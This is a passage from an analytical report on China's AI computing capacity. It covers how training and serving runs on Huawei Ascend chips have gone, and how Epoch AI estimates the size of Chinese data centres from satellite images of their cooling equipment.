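Chinese chips already serve large models to paying customers, and Huawei and the delivery company Meituan have reported large training runs on them. Training is harder than serving. DeepSeek, one of China's most skilled labs, failed at it in 2025, and the teams that succeeded had to rework their models and software to suit the chips. These results show what Chinese engineers can do at access level 2, without imported AI chips.

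### Why training and serving strain different parts

Training depends mainly on the chips' arithmetic speed and long-run reliability. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a run in which the cluster processed about 25 million tokens in each 17-second step. After a chip reads part of the model from memory, it can use that part on thousands of tokens before it needs the next, so its arithmetic speed usually determines how fast training runs. The chips also have to stay synchronized for weeks.

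Training also needs a lot of memory, because the chips store several extra numbers for every parameter. *HyperOffload* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) cites an estimate of about 16 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. At 64 gigabytes per chip, that would fill about 250 chips before any training text was loaded.

Serving has two stages, prefill and then decode. In prefill, the chips read the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, as training does. In decode, they write the answer one token at a time. For each token, they must reread the active parts of the model and the stored results for all the earlier text (the KV cache). They do little arithmetic on each byte they read, so memory bandwidth usually limits their speed. Because users are waiting, an operator has to keep response times short as well as keep the chips busy. A fault disrupts less work than in training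 because it normally stops only one of many copies of the model.

Huawei's hardware is better suited to decode than to training. CloudMatrix 384 can do about 244 operations at 16-bit precision in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, compared with about 310 for Nvidia's NVL72. Its memory is therefore faster relative to its arithmetic, so it falls less far behind Nvidia on work limited by memory speed, such as decode.

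### Huawei's Pangu runs

Huawei has published the most detailed accounts of training on Ascend. It trained Pangu Ultra, a dense model from early 2025 with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 chips at a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of over 50%. That is close to the 55.2% that ByteDance reached with a dense model on Nvidia chips.

Pangu Ultra MoE was harder to train. It has 718 billion parameters, about 39 billion of them active for each token, and its experts have to exchange data constantly. The first version of the training system reached an MFU of only 18.9% on about 4,000 chips. After tuning, it reached 30.0% on about 6,000 chips. The table applies the reported gain from each change to the starting figure.

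| Change, each added to the ones above | MFU |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 18.9% |
| Recalculating some results instead of storing them, and moving others to the host's memory | 21.9% |
| Overlapping communication with computation | 24.3% |
| Helping the host processors hand out work faster | 28.2% |
| Merging several small operations into one | 30.0% |

The largest gain came from the host processors, the general-purpose chips that send tasks to the AI chips. They had been too slow, so the AI chips sat idle between tasks. The engineers cut this idle time, without making the Ascend chips themselves faster, by removing steps that forced the two kinds of chip to wait for each other and by assigning each job to a fixed processor core.

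Huawei also shaped the model to fit the hardware. The team simulated about 10,000 designs, and the simulator's predictions were within about 11% of the measured time in two tests. The team chose a design with 61 layers that were slightly wider than DeepSeek-V3's, because wider layers let the chips do more arithmetic for each byte they move. The design is otherwise very similar to DeepSeek-V3, with 256 experts per layer and eight active for each token.

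The published speeds support the size of the improvement. Each chip processed about 152 tokens per second before tuning and 243 after, a gain of 60%, and MFU rose by 59%. The reported MFU of 30% is harder to confirm. At six operations per active parameter for each token, 243 tokens per second comes to about 57 trillion operations per second. That is 30% of the chip's peak only if the peak is 190 trillion, but the simulations were for the Ascend 910B, which is usually rated at around 300 trillion or more. At that rating, MFU would be below 20%. The team probably also counted the arithmetic of the attention mechanism, which compares each token with the earlier ones and which the six-operation rule leaves out.

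At the tuned speed, the cluster could process 10 trillion tokens in about 79 days. Huawei reports that the finished model performs about as well as DeepSeek-R1, so Ascend chips could train a model near the Chinese frontier of early 2025. But Huawei makes the chips and the software, so its engineers could change either one, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

### Meituan's 50,000 chips

Meituan is the most important example of a customer training on Chinese chips. In June 2026 it released LongCat-2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active for each token. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls it the largest model yet fully trained on Chinese-made chips. The model card for Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* reports more than 35 trillion tokens of training with no rollbacks, meaning engineers never had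 to return to an earlier version of the model because training had gone wrong.

Meituan did not name the chips in LongCat-2.0's cluster. Its launch post mentions "over 50K AI ASICs" (chips designed for one kind of work) but never uses the words "Chinese" or "domestic" (Nugraha, *LongCat 2.0*, 2026). The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) is just as vague about the model's 2025 predecessor, which it says was trained on "tens of thousands of accelerators". However, TechRadar reports that the LongCat-2.0 cluster used Huawei's communication library, which strongly suggests that the chips were Huawei's Ascend processors.

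According to the launch post, each chip also had less memory than the 80 gigabytes of an Nvidia H800, and the machines formed groups of up to 48. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, concludes from the memory that the chips were probably Ascend 910Bs, which have 64 gigabytes, and rules out the 910C because it has 128.

The 910C may still be the chip Meituan used. It consists of two processors with 64 gigabytes each, and Hu and colleagues, among others, count those processors separately when describing a cluster. CloudMatrix 384 also has 48 machines. If Meituan counted processors, its 50,000 "ASICs" were about 25,000 chips, or 65 CloudMatrix systems. That would be equivalent to roughly 20,000 H100s, about twice the size of the cluster of 9,600 Nvidia chips that ByteDance used for a three-month run.

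Cunningham estimates that the run needed about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, based on six operations per active parameter per token, and 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. This looks optimistic because it takes an MFU of 30% from Pangu but applies it to a count of operations that leaves out attention. If Meituan's chips instead did 57 trillion operations per second, the rate for Huawei's chips when counted the same way, and made progress 40% to 75% of the time, the run would have needed 2.7 to 5.1 million chip-days, or 54 to 102 days. This range better fits Meituan's phrase "millions of accelerator-days". LongCat's attention mechanism needs less arithmetic than Pangu's, so the true figure could lie between the two estimates.

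Meituan's engineers also had to work around the hardware. They divided the training work in six different ways and put 135 billion parameters into a table of common word sequences, which uses memory but very little arithmetic. The layout of the cluster raised training speed by about 30%, and the company reports a total gain of more than 35% over a simple version of its system.

The account is plausible and consistent, but Meituan has not published a technical paper or the run's duration, MFU or failure rate. A run with "no rollbacks" could still have had many breakdowns, because a cluster can stop and resume from a recent checkpoint without losing the run. The evidence is therefore good that a Chinese customer can finish a very large run on Chinese chips, but weak on how efficiently it did so.

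LongCat-2.0 is a good model, though not a leading one. Meituan reports that it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, compared with 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Meituan tested LongCat-2.0 itself and took the other scores from those companies' reports. Cunningham cites independent benchmarks that put it nearer to smaller models such as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. American labs have released much stronger models since.

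### DeepSeek's failed attempt

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips but had not managed a successful run, even with a team of Huawei engineers in its office. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for serving.

Software and stability are the more likely causes of the failure. DeepSeek had years of programs written for CUDA, while Huawei's team had built Pangu around Ascend from the start. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, since DeepSeek's engineers were among the best in the world at fitting models to Nvidia hardware. The model's general design can't explain it either, because Huawei had just trained a very similar model to DeepSeek-V3. The failure shows how much time a lab can lose by changing chips, and a lab racing its rivals may reasonably decide not to try.

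Reports disagree on whether DeepSeek used Chinese chips to train its next major model, V4. Huawei announced support for V4 when DeepSeek released a preview in April 2026. Reuters later reported that Huawei's Ascend chips had done some of the training, but TechRadar reports that V4-Pro used Chinese chips only for serving. The two reports may be using different definitions of training. After pre-training, the long initial stage, a lab improves its model partly by having it write huge numbers of answers and scoring them. This work resembles serving, so Ascend chips could do much of it even if they weren't used for pre-training.

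Several other Chinese companies have announced training runs on domestic chips. China Telecom announced one in 2024 for a model with a trillion parameters, and iFlytek built a training cluster with Huawei in 2023. Z.ai said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend hardware. These announcements make it less likely that successful training depends on Huawei's own staff, but an image generator is much easier to train than a frontier language model.

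### Serving on CloudMatrix 384

Zuo and colleagues measured how fast CloudMatrix 384 could serve DeepSeek-R1. Each Ascend 910C processed 6,688 prompt tokens per second during prefill and generated 1,943 tokens per second during decode, with each user waiting less than 50 milliseconds for the next token.

Serving takes about two operations per token for each of DeepSeek-R1's 37 billion active parameters. At these speeds, prefill used about 33% of the 910C's 8-bit peak, and decode used less than 10%. Decode left most of the chip's arithmetic units unused, so it mattered less at that stage that Huawei's were weaker than Nvidia's.

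Faster responses reduce each chip's total output. With a limit of 50 milliseconds per token, one chip can serve about 97 users at once. When the engineers cut the limit to 15 milliseconds, the chip's output fell to 538 tokens per second, enough for about eight users.

According to the Huawei team, CloudMatrix produced more tokens per unit of peak arithmetic than Nvidia's H100 and H800 did in published results. This comparison favours Huawei in decode, where memory bandwidth matters more, because the 910C has about a quarter more bandwidth per unit of arithmetic than an H800. It should therefore do better on this measure even with equally good software. The result is still impressive, because it means the software wasted little of the hardware's potential on this model.

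Huawei's cloud division later reported a peak of 2,400 tokens per second per chip, in *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod*. The test used prompts and answers of exactly 2,000 tokens each and finished all the prefill before decode began, conditions that would not occur with real users. The system predicted one extra token at each step, and about 90% of these predictions were correct. Each step took 95 milliseconds and produced 1.9 tokens on average, or one every 50 milliseconds.

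The same engineers describe a realistic workload on 16 servers, with an average prompt of 13,000 tokens and an average answer of 2,100. Users waited 0.9 seconds for the first token and 35 milliseconds for each later one. This is fast enough for a commercial service, but the engineers do not say how many tokens each chip produced, so readers cannot calculate the cost.

Waiting for other chips was a large part of the delay. Sending tokens to their experts and collecting the results took about 36% of decode time. The collection step averaged 312 microseconds but occasionally took nearly 3,000, because every chip had to wait for the slowest.

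Huawei improved reliability in stages. At first, it restarted the whole group of servers whenever a chip failed. Later it restarted prefill and decode separately, and it can now run decode on fewer chips after a failure. If the network drops out briefly, the chips repeat the last step. If part of a chip's memory fails, the software stops using that part, and only some of the current requests are lost. Huawei's engineers have not published how often such failures occur.

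### A field study on 16 chips

Huawei's own engineers tuned those systems. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, July 2026) describes what happened to a user without that advantage. Yu, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, set up two services on one machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips. One used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash to score answers from 20 other models. The other used a version of the model that could also read images to answer questions about pictures.

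Both worked, but only after Yu made 12 corrections to the code of vLLM-Ascend, the adapter that lets the popular serving program vLLM run on Huawei's chips. Some faults appeared only when the model was split between chips in a particular way, which the adapter's developers had apparently never tested. One of these silently corrupted the model's output. Another let the system start up normally but crashed it on the first real request.

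The chips also stopped at irregular intervals under heavy load, with an error indicating that an instruction had tried to use an invalid memory address. A separate program had to check the service every 30 seconds and restart it when necessary. Yu turned off several speed optimisations because they gave wrong results or made the service unstable.

Performance was poor when many requests arrived together. Total output peaked with about four streams of requests and fell with six or more, while dozens of requests waited in a queue.

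Nearly all of these faults were in software. Even the invalid memory addresses, which look like hardware failures, came from Huawei's compiled programs and depended on the load and data size. Yu found no evidence of defective chips. The main hardware constraint was memory. The larger model took up about 540 gigabytes and each chip had 64, so Yu had to divide the model among all 16 chips, which exposed more of the untested code.

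Yu attributes the low limit on requests to Huawei's software rather than to mistakes in tuning. The study can't establish this, because Yu did not run the same services on Nvidia chips. It also covers only one machine, one version of the software and two unusually difficult models, and later versions may have fixed some of the faults. On image questions, the finished service scored at least as well as a reference version, so the chips could produce correct answers once the software worked.

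The gap between this experience and Huawei's own results is perhaps the best measure of how immature CANN is. On a mature platform, an outside user would get much closer to the maker's performance without having to fix the code.

### What CANN lacks beside CUDA

CANN has the same main parts as CUDA: a library of ready-made operations, a compiler, a communication library and the software that starts programs on the chip. The two differ mostly in coverage, speed and how easy they are to fix.

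One gap is in compiling. On Nvidia chips, PyTorch, the program most AI engineers use, can automatically write and merge new operations while a model is running. The Ascend serving software that Yu used has no equivalent, so an operation that isn't in Huawei's library runs more slowly, one instruction at a time. CANN can record a fixed series of instructions and start them together, and Huawei's cloud engineers rely on this for decode. But when Yu used this feature, the software displayed a warning that it was at an early experimental stage and could make the service hang.

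Features that work alone on Ascend chips may also fail when an engineer combines them, for example by using images, a mixture of experts and a new way of splitting the model together. Thousands of companies have tried such combinations on Nvidia chips and reported the faults. Ascend has a much smaller community, and its error messages give a numerical code without identifying the operation that failed.

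Ordinary features can also be slow. Liu and colleagues, some of whom work for Huawei, ran a small model on eight 910Cs to test a feature meant to save time by fetching data before the chip needs it. The feature lengthened the task from 5.5 seconds to 15 because the host processor kept interrupting the chips to arrange the transfers. The researchers' remedy is to have the compiler plan every transfer in advance.

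Huawei's communication library was slow too. Hu and colleagues wrote a replacement that let 96 Huawei chips serve 1.9 times as many requests and made training steps up to 1.4 times faster on 256 chips. Part of the gain came from avoiding unnecessary copies of data. When they applied part of the method to eight Nvidia chips, performance improved by a factor of only 1.3, partly because the method helps more in larger systems.

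CANN could improve quickly, most likely through heavy use by Chinese labs. Each large customer finds faults that Huawei's tests missed, and Huawei has a strong interest in fixing them. Pangu's rise from 18.9% to 30.0% and the gains from the new communication library show how much software improvements can raise performance on the same chips. This process should speed up as export controls and Beijing's purchasing rules push more engineers onto Ascend.

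How much CANN, Huawei's software for its Ascend chips, improves with use depends on whether fixes reach all its users. Yu's 12 corrections applied to one version of the adapter, and an update could undo them. Meituan built its own system and has published few details. According to Cunningham, DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs, so engineers may be getting much more practice at serving models on Ascend than at training frontier models on it. Engineers will also have to retune many operations for Huawei's Ascend 950, which supports 8-bit number formats that the 910C lacks. Other Chinese chipmakers have separate software, so work on a Cambricon or Moore Threads chip does little to improve CANN.

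CANN will therefore probably become good enough for common models fairly soon, while new designs continue to work first and best on Nvidia's chips.

### The leaked DeepSeek transcript

In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spent about four hours answering investors' questions, and a transcript of the private meeting appeared online. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had paused a further fundraising round and that Liang was frustrated by the leak. Bloomberg's report suggests the transcript is at least partly genuine, but doesn't confirm every number in it.

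According to the transcript, DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which Liang considered equal to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The accuracy of that four-to-one ratio depends on the workload. The table uses Cunningham's estimates for the Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's GB300, a recent Blackwell chip.

| Measure | Huawei chips needed to match one GB300 | GB300s that 16,000 Huawei chips would match |
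|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 | 8,000 |
| Serving | 2.9–3.3 | 4,800–5,500 |
| Peak arithmetic | About 5 | 3,200 |
| Training | 8–10 | 1,600–2,000 |

Liang's ratio is therefore reasonable for serving but far too favourable to Huawei for training. The training estimate is worse for Huawei than the ratio of the chips' peak arithmetic speeds because it also accounts for lower utilisation and more time lost to faults.

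Most of these figures come from a model of the hardware rather than from tests, but they can be roughly checked against one measured result. A rack of 72 GB300s processed about 79 billion tokens a day, or 1.1 billion per chip. Cunningham expects 16,000 Ascends to process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion a day with the larger version of V4, or 190 to 300 million per chip. One GB300 would therefore match 3.7 to 5.7 Ascends, though the GB300 test used shorter prompts and software that Nvidia had optimised.

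The type of chip is also uncertain. Liang mentioned the 950 series, but the 950DT wasn't due until late 2026, so any 950s DeepSeek had in July were probably the cheaper 950PR. If so, the 950PR's much slower memory would make the ratio for writing answers worse than the one in the table.

The fleet seems large enough for DeepSeek's customers. Cunningham estimates from the company's revenue and prices that customers use 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, not counting its free chat service. If most of the work went to the smaller version of V4, 16,000 Ascends could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day. They could also do much of the later training that resembles serving. None of this shows that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei chips.

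Cunningham also estimates that, when serving models, the 950DT uses about as much energy per token as the GB300 and a third as much as the 910C. If tests confirm this, Huawei's new chips will avoid most of CloudMatrix's power disadvantage, at least for serving.

### How solid are the large announced clusters?

DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Ulanqab, half of the number that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. They would provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents. The plan is credible in that DeepSeek already uses Ascend chips and needs more capacity, but it doesn't show that Huawei can deliver the chips or that they will work together.

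The cluster is reportedly meant for serving models, not training them, though on paper it could do either. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 950DTs could pre-train a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on utilisation and breakdowns. Even 146 days would be acceptable for a lab with no alternative. DeepSeek's apparent choice to use three times as many chips only for serving suggests either that it doesn't yet trust them with its most valuable training runs or that serving will need them all.

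The claim about Shenzhen's cluster of 10,000 Chinese chips is easier to believe, because Huawei had already trained models on 6,000 to 8,000. If the chips are 910Cs, the cluster has the computing power of about 7,800 H100s, somewhat less than ByteDance used for its three-month run. The evidence would be stronger if the cluster's operators published the MFU and failure rate of a long job that used all the chips.

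China Telecom has issued a tender for 5,248 servers, which would contain about 42,000 AI chips at eight per server. A tender is good evidence that the buyer has a budget and a detailed plan, but not that a working cluster exists. A telecom carrier may also spread the servers over many sites and rent them out in small groups.

The largest claim, which also has the weakest support, comes from an anonymous source who described a Z.ai site of about 1 GW with no Nvidia chips. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 910Cs in CloudMatrix systems use about 23 MW, so a full gigawatt of IT power would run nearly 700,000 of them. That is about 540,000 H100-equivalents, over half of the estimated stock of Chinese-designed chips in China. Newer chips would change these numbers, but Z.ai is very unlikely to have obtained so large a share of the supply by late 2026. If the report is accurate, 1 GW is most likely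 the power the site is designed for, and Z.ai will need years of chip deliveries to use it all.

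## How large are China's biggest AI data centres, and how do outsiders measure them?

The largest Chinese AI data centres that outsiders have measured each have the computing power of roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, less than a tenth of that at the largest American site. The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, which counts a site's cooling units, works out how much power its computers could use, and then estimates how many chips that power would run. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies this method to Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia.

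### From cooling units to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a building's cooling capacity is a good guide to its power. Epoch AI used cooling equipment to decide which of the campus's buildings to count. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power as average servers in the same space, so they need much more cooling. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers. One had three towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and another had no visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI therefore excluded the North zone, which left four apparently finished buildings with dense cooling, two in the West zone and two in the South.

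The next step was to count and measure the cooling units. Epoch AI has a statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of products, that predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies, which the cooling system also has to remove.

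For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the model's estimate of cooling capacity is within 1% of the figure implied by a permit. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gives a total of 210.5 MW. The permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry usually assumes that a flow of three gallons per minute removes about 4.4 kilowatts of heat, so the permit implies 211.7 MW.

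Most estimates are less exact. According to Epoch AI, a unit's real capacity could be between half and twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. In tests against other evidence, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of the same evidence, so it may be less accurate for unfamiliar Chinese equipment.

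Confusing one kind of cooling unit with another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for a building that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

The model's estimate for the four buildings at Horinger is 286 MW of IT power. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI compared this with the capacity of the site's substation (304 MW) and backup generators (230 MW). Both figures are fairly close to the estimate, but neither measures IT power directly. The substation also has to power the cooling. If it can deliver only 304 MW, and the site needs 20% to 40% more than its IT power on hot days, as Epoch AI usually assumes, it could support only 217 to 253 MW of computers. Operators often install enough generators for a site's full load, but some install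 fewer. The true capacity may therefore be somewhat below 286 MW.

### Which buildings are running?

A finished building may still be empty, so Epoch AI looked for signs of operation. One image shows what seems to be water vapour above the cooling towers of Building 1. In others, some of the fans have coloured "ghosts", because a satellite camera usually records each colour at a slightly different moment and a moving fan blade is in a different place each time. Cars were also parked in front of Building 4.

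Three of the four buildings showed such signs by August 2026, but Building 2 did not. According to a local government notice, Building 2 completed an official acceptance procedure around 23 September, and Epoch AI allows three more months for installing servers.

Epoch AI also assumes that not every rack is full. It applies the reported occupancy rate for the whole Horinger district, about 76%, to Huawei's buildings, which lowers the total for the four buildings from 286 MW to about 216 MW. The three buildings already running account for 170 MW of that.

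### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing IT power by the power per chip. It infers the type of chip from Huawei's sales over time, assuming chips go into use four months after their sale. Building 1 opened in June 2025, so it would have a mixture of Ascend 910Bs and newer 910Cs, while the later buildings would have only 910Cs. A longer delay would mean more of the weaker 910Bs in Building 1, but would probably change little in the other buildings.

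The result is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. At 170 megawatts, that is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, close to the 1.4 kilowatts implied by Cunningham's estimate for CloudMatrix systems.

Cottier and Bye count each 910C as 0.76 H100-equivalents. A 910B is worth about 0.3, assuming that its 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak of roughly 300 trillion operations per second. The total is then:

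105,000 × 0.76 + 8,000 × 0.3 = 79,800 + 2,400 = 82,200

Epoch AI gives 81,000 H100-equivalents, and rounding is enough to explain the difference. The true inputs could be as low as 104,500 chips and 0.755 H100-equivalents per chip, which would reduce the total to about 81,300.

We can check whether the number is possible by comparing it with Huawei's total sales. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have received a little over a tenth of them. That seems reasonable for one of Huawei's own flagship sites.

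### How uncertain is the estimate?

Epoch AI's 90% interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. It is probably this wide mainly because Epoch AI estimates IT power from cooling equipment. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.5 for 90% of them. Uncertainty about power alone would therefore put Horinger between about 53,000 and 125,000 H100-equivalents.

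Other assumptions have to account for the rest. If Huawei's racks were all full, the estimate would rise to about 107,000. Building 5 matters even more, because it provides nearly half of the site's computing power. Without it, the total would be 41,000. Epoch AI judged the building operational after seeing moving fans in an image from 18 August. The fans suggest that some servers were running, but they don't show that the building was as full as Epoch AI assumes.

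Epoch AI has already cut its estimate for Horinger by 31% between 4 September and November. Globaïa (2026) published a copy of the September data, which listed about 155,000 Ascend 910Cs and 117,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger.

Most of the change came from later opening dates. Epoch AI had assumed that servers were running three months after a building looked complete, but later relied more on direct signs of activity. This moved the estimated opening of Building 4 from July 2025 to May 2026, and of Building 2 from February to December 2026. Leaving out Building 2 explains about 23,000 of the 36,000 H100-equivalents removed from the total, and lower estimates of each building's power explain the other 13,000.

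### Colossus 2 and the other Chinese sites

The table compares Horinger with SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data centre Epoch AI knows of, and with two other Chinese sites. The last column is H100-equivalents divided by IT power.

| Site | Chips, according to Epoch AI | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
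| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 557 |
| Huawei Horinger | Mostly Ascend 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | 189 |

Colossus 2 has about 18 times as much computing power as Horinger, because it has 7.3 times as much electrical power and gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt.

Cottier and Bye gave the ratio as 14 on 12 November, and the difference reflects how fast Colossus 2 is growing. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put the site at about 946 MW, behind Amazon's New Carlisle campus. Epoch AI has since raised its estimates of the site's power by 300 MW, more than the total IT power of any Chinese site in the table, and of its computing power by about 340,000 H100-equivalents, over four times the computing power at Horinger.

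Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: the landlord VNET's campus in Bayin Ulanqab and Huawei's campus in Wuhu, eastern China. VNET's estimated total is about 50% higher than Horinger's but well within Horinger's margin of error.

The two estimates also assume different amounts of power per chip. Epoch AI believes both sites run on the 910C, yet its figures imply about 1.4 kilowatts per chip at VNET's site and 1.5 or more at Horinger. This difference accounts for most of the gap in the last column, so the table isn't evidence that VNET's halls are more efficient.

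VNET's figure is probably less reliable. Epoch AI dated most of those buildings with the same three-month rule that made its earlier estimate for Horinger too high. It also doesn't know whose chips they are, and lists ByteDance as the owner and user only as speculation. If each Ascend 910C is equivalent to 0.76 H100s, the site would need about 162,000 of them to match the figure. VNET's campus and Horinger would then have nearly 30% of all the 910Cs sold by March 2026, which is possible but leaves less room for error than Horinger's share alone.

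Epoch AI expects VNET's campus to reach 700 MW and 388,000 H100-equivalents in late 2027, about a quarter of what Colossus 2 already has. Reaching that computing capacity with 910Cs would take about 510,000 chips, more than half of all the 910Cs sold by March 2026. VNET's tenants seem more likely to use later chips or to fill the new buildings more slowly.

Xataka reports that Huawei's Wuhu campus should reach about 151,000 H100-equivalents by December 2027. That would take about 200,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 300,000 of the newer 950DTs, which have lower peak 8-bit performance. Huawei designed the campus for clusters of more than 100,000 chips, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила четырёхуровневый 3D-ЦОД в качестве эталона для ИИ-кластеров*. That figure describes what the buildings should eventually support, not their current computing power.

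### Why Alibaba's site looks so small

Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei, north-west of Beijing, has almost the same IT power as Horinger but only 40% as many H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* attributes the difference to the chips, which Epoch believes are Nvidia H20s. Nvidia weakened the H20 to comply with American export rules, and its peak computing speed is 15% of the H100's. According to the data that Globaïa copied, Zhangbei has about 213,000 H20s, nearly twice as many chips as Horinger.

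About half of this 169 MW estimate has little direct support, because only about 85 MW comes from buildings that already looked ready in the images. In an image from September 2025, Buildings 1 to 3 had new chillers and the substation was connected to transmission lines, so Epoch AI considered those buildings operational. In December, some of the chillers on Buildings 4 and 5 seemed to have snow in their fan openings, which a working chiller would have melted. Epoch AI nevertheless assumed that Buildings 4 to 6 were ready by 3 January 2026, less than two weeks after the December image.

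The H100-equivalent is also a poor measure of how well H20s serve models to users. Nvidia left the chip with very fast memory, and memory speed usually limits how quickly a chip can generate text. The H20 can read about 4 terabytes per second (TB/s), compared with 3.35 for the H100. If memory speed were the only limit, 213,000 H20s would generate as much text as about 250,000 H100s, nearly eight times their H100-equivalent count based on peak arithmetic speed.

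The chips at Zhangbei would have about two and a half times the total memory bandwidth of those at Horinger, despite having less than half the peak arithmetic throughput. This estimate uses CloudMatrix's memory bandwidth of 1,230 TB/s for 384 chips, or 3.2 TB/s for each 910C.

The H20 is weak at training and at reading long prompts, which both need a lot of arithmetic. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts about 1.5 million H20s, which together have the peak arithmetic speed of only about 224,000 H100s. But it describes the H20 as arguably better than an H100 for serving models. If that count is right, Zhangbei has about one in seven of those H20s.

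Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950DT, creates a similar problem. Epoch AI expects a fifth AI building to open at Horinger in February 2028, with capacity for 100,000 of these chips. At 76% occupancy, it would add 37,000 H100-equivalents on 135 MW, or about 274 per megawatt. By this measure, the new building would be much less efficient than the existing ones, even though Cunningham estimates that the 950DT uses a third as much energy per token served as the 910C.

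### What satellite images cannot show

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that it is hard to determine the type and number of chips in a data centre, or the power they use, from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which cites them, accepts that the images can't show chips but argues that they are still useful for checking construction claims and making broad estimates of capacity. It found inconsistencies between company announcements and images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis.

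The type of chip can change an estimate more than any likely error in measuring power. Horinger's 170 MW would give about 200,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's computing power per megawatt, but only 32,000 at Zhangbei's. Mistaking one Chinese-made chip for another would cause a smaller error, and Huawei is very unlikely to fill its own campus with Nvidia chips. The risk of a large error is greater for VNET's campus because Epoch AI isn't sure who owns the equipment. If the tenant had installed H20s, the site would have about 42,000 H100-equivalents, a third of the published estimate.

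Outsiders also can't learn much from images about how well an operator uses its chips. Epoch AI says average power use is typically 60% to 80% of a site's capacity because of idle time and maintenance. For Horinger, that would be 102 to 136 MW. Even a precise heat measurement wouldn't give model FLOP utilisation (MFU), since chips also use power when they repeat work after a failure. Outsiders have to rely on the companies' own papers for MFU figures.

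Satellites can't show whether the buildings at a site work together. Epoch AI generally groups buildings less than 10 kilometres apart into one data centre, whether or not a network joins them. The coordinates in Globaïa's copy place the Horinger campus in an area nearly five kilometres long. Huawei could connect the buildings with optical cable and use them for one training run, or it could rent them out separately. If it rented them out separately, the largest cluster might be only Building 5, with about 40,000 H100-equivalents. That would still be about four times the size of the cluster of 9,600 Nvidia chips that ByteDance used for a three-month run.

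Epoch AI may also have missed large sites. It estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Many of the missing sites are probably smaller than 100 MW, and some may be in ordinary city buildings with no recognisable cooling equipment outside. Even some large buildings are hard to assess. Amazon's standard design has no obvious external fans, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of chips. Chinese substations are often indoors, which removes another clue. Huawei's four-level design at Wuhu stacks cooling, computers, power equipment and backup supplies, and if the backup generators are inside, analysts can't count them.

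Missing sites matter most for claims about which Chinese data centre is largest. Tom's Hardware relays a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed source, that Z.ai has finished building its 1 GW site and switched on part of it. The finished site would have more than four times the IT power of VNET's campus. Images could show whether it has enough cooling for a gigawatt, which would take more than 30 towers like those at Google's Omaha building, but not how many of its racks have chips.

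## Which parts still come from abroad, and what has China built without them?

Chinese companies can make almost everything in an AI data centre, but they can't yet make enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or advanced logic for all the AI chips they want. They still buy hard drives, many network switch chips and some small parts of optical modules from foreign companies. The buildings, cooling and power equipment depend least on imports.

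Chips that count as Chinese can contain major foreign parts. The best-documented example is Huawei's Ascend 910C, which is used in most of the Huawei systems that outsiders have been able to assess.

### Inside the Ascend 910C

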